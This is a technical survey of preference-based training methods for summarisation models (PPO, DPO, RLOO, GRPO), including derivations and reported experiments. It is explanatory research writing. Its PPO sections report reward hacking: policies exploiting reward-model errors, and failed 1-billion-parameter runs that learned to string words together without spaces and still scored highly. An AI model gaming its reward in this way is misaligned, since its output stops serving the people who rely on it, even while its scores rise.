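# DPO, PPO, BRIO and SLiC for aligning summarisation models: how they compare

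## Why summarisation models are trained on comparisons

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO), BRIO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are four methods for training a language model to write better summaries. All four usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate summaries written by people. They then add information about which of two summaries of the same text is better, which imitation alone does not provide. The methods differ in where that information comes from and how the training objective uses it. This report covers their use in abstractive summarisation, in which the model writes its own sentences rather than only extracting them from the source.

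### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the document x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it picks an end marker. The probability of a whole summary y of T tokens is the product of T such probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

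$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the sequence log-probability. The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over summaries of x. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer summaries tend to have lower totals. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of summaries sampled from a 6.7-billion-parameter model and found that the longer one had the higher log-probability only about 26% of the time.

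Greedy search, the simplest decoding procedure, takes the most probable token at every step. As Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, it can miss the most probable summary because a less likely token may lead to a much more likely continuation. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the k most probable partial summaries at each step, which takes roughly k times as much compute. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability.

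### What imitation teaches

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a document with its human-written reference summary y* and adjusts the model to maximise log π(y*|x). This is maximum-likelihood training. The equivalent loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

At every position, the target puts all the probability on the reference token. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, call this a one-point distribution, under which a model with zero loss would give zero probability to every summary except the reference. Label smoothing, a common refinement, moves a little of the target probability to the other tokens, but spreads it evenly over good and bad substitutes.

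Maximum likelihood training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, as Stiennon and colleagues point out. Suppose the reference reads "The council approved the bridge", and after "The council" the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that token is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "backed" or to "rejected", although a model that gives it to "rejected" would write a false summary two times in five. Maximum likelihood also pushes the model towards every summary in the training data, including the poor ones.

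Tests using word overlap and human judgement both suggest that a model learns very little about summary quality as a by-product of its training. Liu and colleagues had BART, a pretrained model common in summarisation research, generate several summaries of each news article, and kept the best and the worst according to an automatic score based on word overlap. BART gave the better summary the higher probability in 54.8% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the data of Stiennon and colleagues, the log-probabilities of their 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model agreed with human choices between its own samples 54.3% of the time; for a 1.3-billion-parameter model the figure was 58.7%.

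### Practice at recovering from mistakes

In maximum-likelihood training, the model always predicts the next token of a human-written text. When it generates text, it continues from its own tokens, some of which are wrong. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias and warn that errors may accumulate as the text grows.

Researchers disagree about how much these errors accumulate. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) borrow a bound from imitation learning. If the average error per token on human-written contexts is ε, the total error over T generated tokens lies between Tε, with no accumulation, and T²ε. They had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens, and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to stand in for the true distribution. Error grew almost with the square of length. It exceeded the no-accumulation case by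 39% under plain sampling and 61% under greedy search.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had found almost no such effect. They gave a transformer either real Wikipedia prefixes or prefixes it had generated itself, and scored what it wrote next. If errors compound, real prefixes should help, and help more as they get longer. For prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the scores differed by less than 1%, and the gap showed no clear growth with length. Real prefixes beat prefixes with their words shuffled by only 6 to 10%, which the researchers take as a sign that the model can recover from a distorted history. The two experiments used different distance measures and, perhaps more importantly, very different lengths. Errors have much less room to compound in a 40-token summary than in a 512-token passage.

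*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a 2024 paper on imitation learning, attributes error growth to difficulties in fitting the distribution and casts doubt on the idea that next-token training has a fundamental limit. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee on next-token training does not worsen with length if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution. Otherwise, the trained model can be further from the true distribution than the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to length, and no objective built as a sum of per-token losses avoids this. This is a reason to consider objectives defined on whole summaries, though the theorem does not establish that DPO, PPO, BRIO or SLiC does better.

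The problem persists in newer models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports it in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned reasoning from texts written by larger models. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) trained small T5 models to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset by matching a larger T5's probabilities for each token. The small models improved about 2.1 times as much when they trained on their own summaries as they did with standard distillation on fixed texts. Training on a model's own output therefore seems to matter even for short summaries. But it does not teach the model which of two summaries readers would choose, because the larger T5 had itself learned to imitate reference summaries.

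### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of two summaries of one document, y⁺ and y⁻, and a label that marks y⁺ as the better. Researchers generally ask people for these choices because comparing two summaries is more reliable than rating one alone, as Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *SLiC-HF*.

The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to numerical scores. It assumes that each summary has a score r, and that the probability of a judge choosing one summary over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

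$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

If two summaries have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring summary a probability of about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives it about 0.95. Adding the same constant to the score of every summary of a document doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

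A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference pairs. To build theirs, Stiennon and colleagues added a layer that outputs one number to an SFT model, then trained it to minimise −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). The loss is 0.31 when the preferred summary scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The trained model can detect the kind of error to which likelihood gives no special weight. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

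Training towards a score can carry a policy a long way from the model it started as. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. With P split 80/20 between two outcomes and Q split 50/50, it is 0.19 from P to Q and 0.22 from Q to P. Maximum likelihood corresponds to the forward direction, from the data to the model, which, as Agarwal and colleagues explain, makes a model of limited capacity spread its probability over everything in the data. The KL penalty in preference training normally runs the other way: it averages over the policy's own summaries and compares the policy with a reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. (The reference model has nothing to do with the reference summary, despite the name.)

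### Automatic scores and their ceiling

Human choices between summaries are expensive to collect. It is cheaper to generate several candidate summaries with a model and rank them with an automatic metric, nearly always ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a candidate and the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. This method works on any dataset with reference summaries and needs no new labels.

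ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, which is a crude proxy for quality. If the reference is "The council approved the bridge", the false summary "The council rejected the bridge" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.80, while the fair paraphrase "Councillors backed the crossing" gets 0.22. The reference itself gets the maximum score of 1, so a summary that improves on it by using different words scores lower. Zhao and colleagues stress this limit because reference summaries often come from web pages and may be mediocre.

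Reference summaries can be worse than mediocre. Labellers working for Stiennon and colleagues rated the references in CNN/DailyMail, a large news dataset, 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. Length explains most of that gap, but after a correction for length the opening sentences still scored 5.68. The researchers then read 20 cases where labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article.

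ROUGE also becomes less informative as models improve. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs sampled from SFT models, but on about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback. People also found the pairs from the feedback-trained model harder to judge. Labellers agreed with one another on about 60% of them, compared with 71% for samples from the SFT model of the same size. The reward model still matched the labellers on 62% of the pairs from the feedback-trained model.

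### Win rates and judges

Most experiments on preference training report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one system's summary over another's. When the opponent is the reference summary, a win rate of 50% means the judge picks each equally often. Length distorts the figure, because judges often favour a longer summary that covers more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated this effect with a regression on which systems were compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. Removing the effect lowered the preference for their feedback-trained models by about 5 percentage points.

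The judge may also be a model. Zhao and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on human comparisons. It picked the same summary as the human label in 73% of held-out pairs, close to the 72% rate at which human labellers agreed with each other in the same body of data. Circularity is a more serious concern than accuracy, because in some of their experiments the same ranking model also chose the training pairs. A high win rate therefore partly reflects how well the policy fitted that judge. The researchers checked selected results with human raters, and results without such a check deserve more caution.

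### The datasets

CNN/DailyMail and XSum are two datasets that recur in this literature. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the "highlights" that the news sites published beside them. XSum pairs BBC articles with very short summaries that reuse little of the article's wording. Neither includes human preferences, so researchers who use them tend to rely on ROUGE.

The TL;DR dataset consists of Reddit posts with summaries written by the people who posted them. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, and kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would vary less. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships. Zhao and colleagues report about 117,000 posts for training and 64,000 human comparisons.

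OpenAI collected those comparisons in batches from paid labellers it trained and monitored. A labeller first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Most pairs received a single label. The summaries came from SFT models of several sizes, models already trained on earlier feedback, and the Reddit posters. Over 40% of the pairs included the poster's own summary.

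Summaries sampled from the model being trained are on-policy, and those from any other source are off-policy. When the TL;DR comparisons are reused to train a new model, nearly all of them are therefore off-policy. Offline training uses a fixed set of summaries, while online training keeps sampling new ones from the current model. Offline training can still use summaries the model generated itself, but these become less representative of its output with every update.

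PPO samples summaries from the model during training and raises the probability of those that a reward model scores well, with a KL penalty to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. DPO trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. BRIO trains the model to assign higher probabilities to candidate summaries with higher ROUGE scores. SLiC pushes the log-probability of a better summary above that of a worse one by a set margin, and its variant SLiC-HF uses human preferences to decide which summary is better.

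## PPO: training against a learned reward

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train summarisation policies against a reward model fitted to the TL;DR comparisons. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the 2020 pipeline with open models and documents 25 details of how to make it work.

### Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

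Stiennon and colleagues collected the comparisons in rounds, beginning with summaries sampled from an SFT model. After each round, they trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, used it to produce better summaries, and sent samples of those to be compared. They trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on about 64,700. About 8,700 of the final set compared two samples from one PPO-trained policy, so the last reward models were trained partly on the kind of summary that PPO produces.

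The labels were noisy. On samples from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward models worse, and leaving out the less reliable workers did not improve them.

The loss for the reward model r is the average of the Bradley-Terry loss over the set D of labelled pairs:

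$$L_{RM} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

After training, the researchers shifted the scores so that reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score then means that the reward model estimates a summary to be better than a typical Reddit poster's.

A policy could exploit some of the reward model's errors. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the new version higher about 65% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three, and the larger model did so about one time in four.

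### The penalised reward

For each summary that the policy samples, the training code subtracts a KL penalty from the reward model's score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The difference in brackets is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, or log-ratio for short. It can be negative for a single summary, but on average it equals the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. Their final policies had a KL divergence of 18 (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 (6.7 billion), so the penalty lowered their reward by an average of 0.9 and 0.7 points.

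The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of writing and keeps its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. When the researchers weakened the penalty far enough, labellers' preference for the summaries fell while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising.

This reward does not use a reference summary, so the researchers could train on a larger set of posts, including those whose own summaries had failed their quality filter. They held out about 5% of the 287,790 posts for validation.

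### Assigning credit to tokens

For PPO, every token is an action. The state s_t is the post plus the tokens written so far, and the episode ends when the policy picks the end marker. The reward model scores only finished summaries, so the reward at each step is

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \; + \; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

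and these add up to R(x,y). One score at the end of a 40-token summary gives little indication of which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a value network V, which predicts from each partial summary how much reward is still to come. The prediction error at step t is

$$d_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with V set to zero after the last token. Suppose the value network predicts 0.6 after "The council" and −0.9 once the policy has added "rejected", when the article reports that the council approved the bridge. Ignoring the KL term, d_t is −1.5, and the false word takes the blame at once, long before the reward model gives its score.

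The advantage of a token estimates how much better things went after it than the value network had expected. PPO normally computes it by generalised advantage estimation, a weighted sum of the errors from that token onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \kappa^{\,l}\, d_{t+l}$$

The weight κ, which most papers write as λ, lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the advantage equals the reward that followed minus the prediction V(s_t), which is a noisy but unbiased estimate. At κ = 0 the advantage depends entirely on the value network's next prediction, which reduces the noise but passes on the network's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95. At that setting, an unexpected final score counts for about 13% of its size at a token 40 steps earlier, so the early tokens in a summary depend heavily on the value network.

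### The clipped update

A policy gradient method raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The simplest versions make one update per batch of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from the same batch without letting the policy drift too far from the version that had generated it. Their objective, which training maximises, is

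$$L^{CLIP} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The average runs over the tokens in the batch. π_old is the policy that sampled the batch, ρ_t measures how much a token's probability has changed since sampling, and the clip function keeps ρ_t within ε of 1.

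Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. The objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 if it is negative. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms still allows errors to be corrected. If an update has accidentally raised a token with a negative advantage to 0.15, the unclipped term applies and the next update can bring the probability back down.

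Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty, it was −0.39, mainly because of one task. The best variant that replaced clipping with a KL penalty on each update reached 0.74. However, the robot policies started from random parameters, unlike a summarisation policy, which starts from a model that already writes fluent text.

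PPO for summarisation restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping limits the size of each step by comparing the policy with π_old, which the training code refreshes for every batch. The KL penalty limits the total distance the policy moves by comparing it with π_ref, which never changes. Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch and trained on a million sampled summaries in total. The value network learns alongside the policy by minimising the squared error of its predictions.

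| Network | Starts from | Updated during PPO | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Writes the summaries |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | SFT model, then trained on comparisons | No | Scores each finished summary |
| Value network | Reward model | Yes | Predicts the remaining reward at each token |

The value network could share parameters with the policy to save memory. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because value updates might damage the pretrained policy early in training, and in their comparison the separate networks reached a higher reward.

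### What people thought of the summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and asked labellers to choose between each model's summary and the Reddit poster's own. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than the smaller one, and still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. Length differences explain about a third of the larger policy's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

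Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. PPO beat supervised training on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy's summaries, compared with 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the reference summaries. The PPO policy's ROUGE score was slightly lower than the SFT model's, so it would have looked slightly worse if judged by ROUGE alone.

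The comparison with SFT controls for model size and pretraining, but not for human effort. The reward models were trained on thousands of hours of labelling, while the SFT models were trained only on summaries written by Reddit users. A fairer test would have been to pay the labellers to write good summaries for the same number of hours and fine-tune on those, which the researchers considered but found too expensive. The results show that the pipeline improves on imitating Reddit posters, but not whether labellers' time is better spent choosing between summaries or writing them.

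The gain may also come more from the reward model than from PPO. The researchers tried best-of-N, which needs no further training. It samples N summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. At the same average reward, labellers rated best-of-N and PPO summaries similar in quality. Best-of-N stayed closer to the SFT model, with a KL divergence of 5.2 even at N = 512, but it has to generate N candidates for every post.

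### Transfer to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues next gave their Reddit-trained models articles from CNN/DailyMail, without any training on news. Labellers rated the results on the same scale.

| Summary written by | Trained on summaries from | Mean length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.3B | TL;DR | 138 | 4.26 |
| SFT, 6.7B | TL;DR | 127 | 4.41 |
| PPO, 1.3B | TL;DR | 166 | 4.86 |
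| PPO, 6.7B | TL;DR | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT, 6.7B | CNN/DailyMail | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5, 11B | CNN/DailyMail | 316 | 5.92 |
| News site (reference) | – | 314 | 5.54 |

At 6.7 billion parameters, PPO raised the Reddit-trained SFT model's score by 0.84 points, to within 0.15 points of a model of the same size fine-tuned on news. The PPO summaries were 48 characters longer than the SFT model's, which could account for 0.2 to 0.4 of the 0.84 points, judging by how ratings rose with length within each model. They were still much shorter than the news-trained models' summaries, and the researchers expected longer ones to score higher.

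Nearly matching the reference summaries is a modest achievement on this dataset, since labellers rated the first three sentences of the article above both the references and the model's summaries. How well the reward model transferred to news is perhaps more useful. With no training on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, while labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%.

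### The open reproduction

Huang and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each size with four random seeds. Instead of human judges, they used GPT-3.5 to compare each summary with the reference, showing the two in random order.

Their 25 details are not ranked. They switched off only one to measure its effect on PPO: reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in a batch to a standard spread. Whitening lowered the win rate and shortened the summaries, but at equal length PPO performed about the same with and without it. They justify the other details by how the algorithm works and what happened in training.

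The handling of the end marker has the clearest justification. Many programmers use the same token to end a text and to pad shorter texts in a batch. The training code then ignores the end marker along with the padding, and the model never learns to stop. This causes a second problem in PPO, because the reward model is trained only on its output at the end marker. Its outputs at other tokens are meaningless, and in practice almost always negative, so a summary without an end marker has no valid score. Huang and colleagues had the policy generate 53 tokens, cut the text at the first end marker, and gave a fixed reward of −1 if there was none. They believe that the original study did the same, which would explain why its policies always finished within the limit.

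Whether a reward of −1 penalises an unfinished summary depends on the scale of the rewards. The researchers followed the original in shifting the scores so that reference summaries averaged 0, which puts an unfinished summary one point below the average reference. A finished summary can score lower. In two printed examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to complete summaries from a small SFT model.

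They also initialised the value network from the reward model. By the end of training, it worked like a reward model for partial summaries, making a prediction at every token. They cite earlier evidence that this initialisation improves the first updates and reduces drift, but they didn't compare it with random initialisation. The ablation by Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the value network should share parameters with the policy, so it doesn't show which initialisation is better either.

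Stiennon and colleagues chose a different learning rate for each training stage and model size; for PPO they used 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smaller policy and 7 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger. In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout and still reproduced the gains from increasing model size. They also disabled dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time, so ρ_t is not 1 even before the first update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

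Larger models did better at every stage. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 62.8% at the smallest size to 66.9% and 68.9% at the two larger ones. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. These win rates can't be compared with those from 2020, which came from human judges. The PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT models. PPO still did better than SFT when the researchers compared summaries of similar length, but its win rate rose with length, which could reflect better coverage or a bias towards long summaries in GPT-3.5.

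Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence climbed to about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together in long strings without spaces. These runs still scored higher than the others on the training objective, the penalised reward. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but the reward model scored the strings highly enough to offset this. The most likely explanation is a weak reward model. The reward model at this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones.

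Huang and colleagues also tested whether DPO learns preferences as accurately as a reward model does. A DPO-trained policy has an implicit reward, β times the log-ratio between its own probability for a summary and the reference model's, which can be used to rank the summaries in a pair. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the same comparisons in the same order, with the same settings and β = 0.05 for DPO. The implicit reward was less accurate than the reward model on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. It also tended to fall during training for both preferred and rejected summaries. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a reward model has the easier task because it can change its score through one output layer, whereas DPO must shift the probabilities of many tokens.

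### Doing without the value network

The value network is a second large model to store and train, and its mistakes bias the updates. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that training language models rarely requires one. A fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so policy gradients are much less noisy than in robotics, where learning starts from scratch. Only the finished summary gets a score, so the whole summary can count as one action.

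That leads back to REINFORCE, a much older policy gradient method. It moves the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in parameters that would make the summary more probable, and b is a baseline, for example the average reward over training so far. A summary that beats the baseline becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. As long as b does not depend on the summary in question, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update.

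RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples k summaries of the same document and uses the mean reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each:

$$\hat{A}_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

A baseline computed separately for each post rises with the rewards when the post is easy to summarise, which an average over all of training can't do. Leaving a summary's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

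Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dates from 2024 and also samples a group of summaries, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}$$

It then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective. In its standard form, it adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, so R_i is the reward before any penalty. RLOO instead subtracts the penalty from the reward.

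For four summaries with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, RLOO gives advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, and GRPO gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the rewards were ten times smaller, the RLOO advantages would shrink in proportion but GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO therefore weights a group of nearly identical summaries, where the differences may be mostly noise, as heavily as a group in which one summary is clearly best.

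To test their argument, Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on a dialogue dataset and varied κ. Reward was highest at κ = 1, where the value network serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as κ decreased. Removing clipping made no meaningful difference, and clipping had affected the loss less than 5% of the time. These tests measured reward on dialogue, not summary quality, though the researchers also report higher win rates for REINFORCE and RLOO than for PPO on TL;DR. The 2026 review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still lists the memory saved by dropping the value network as RLOO's advantage over PPO.

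Researchers have since applied GRPO to summarisation, mostly with rewards that don't come from human comparisons. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a score for covering the right topics with one for length, and uses GRPO partly because it needs no value network. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on CNN/DailyMail and on BillSum, a dataset of US bills, with eight summaries per group. It compares GRPO using equally weighted rewards to a variant designed to balance competing rewards, and relies mainly on an automatic evaluator of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

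*MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) summarises long documents with images and uses fixed rules to score keywords, agreement between text and images, ROUGE and length. It presents this as a way to avoid the cost and instability of reward models based on language models. Its GRPO stage needs neither a value network nor a learned model of human preference, although the image score depends on a separate captioning model. The quality of the rules therefore limits the policy, and one of them is ROUGE, which in the 2020 experiments stopped matching human judgements once the summaries had improved.

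## DPO: training on preference pairs without a reward model

PPO learns from human comparisons through a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for this model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They derived the policy that maximises the penalised reward and used it to turn the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy itself. DPO can therefore train on a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling from the policy.

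### From the penalised reward to a loss

For a document x, PPO looks for the policy that maximises the average penalised reward R(x,y), which is the reward model's score r(x,y) minus the KL penalty. Writing out the penalty and dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]$$

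The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(r/β). These products do not generally add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

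The quantity to minimise is now

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters. It is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, which makes π* the best policy.

Suppose the reference model could write only three summaries of the article about the bridge:

| Summary | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | log(π*/π_ref), β = 1 |
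|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the bridge" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| "The council debated the bridge" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.51 |
| "The council rejected the bridge" | −1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −1.51 |

With real summaries nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every text the model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸⁸ different texts of 40 tokens. Earlier researchers already knew the formula for π*, but this sum made it hard to use. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

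$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

In the example, with β = 1, each reward equals the value in the last column plus 0.51, which is log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two summaries of the same document, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big)$$

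For "approved" against "rejected", the difference is 0.49 + 1.51 = 2. That matches the gap between their rewards and gives a preference probability of 0.88.

The last step puts the policy in training in place of the unknown π* and maximises the probability of the human labels:

$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

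This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of r. The implicit reward can still represent any pattern of preferences that an ordinary reward function could produce, provided that the reference model gives every summary a nonzero probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by showing that subtracting a suitable constant for each document turns any reward function into an implicit reward. This subtraction changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

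### What an update does

Most of DPO's behaviour depends on one number for each pair, which measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred summary since training began:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The loss for the pair is −log σ(βh). The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every pair begins with h = 0 and a loss of 0.69, whichever summary the model finds more probable. The gradient of the loss is

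$$\nabla L_{DPO} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the y⁺ term raises the preferred summary's log-probability and the y⁻ term lowers the other's. If the two summaries open with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly. For example, with "The council approved the bridge" and "The council rejected the bridge", learning starts at the third word. From there on, every token in a summary gets the same weight. DPO has no equivalent of PPO's value network to estimate which words made a summary better or worse.

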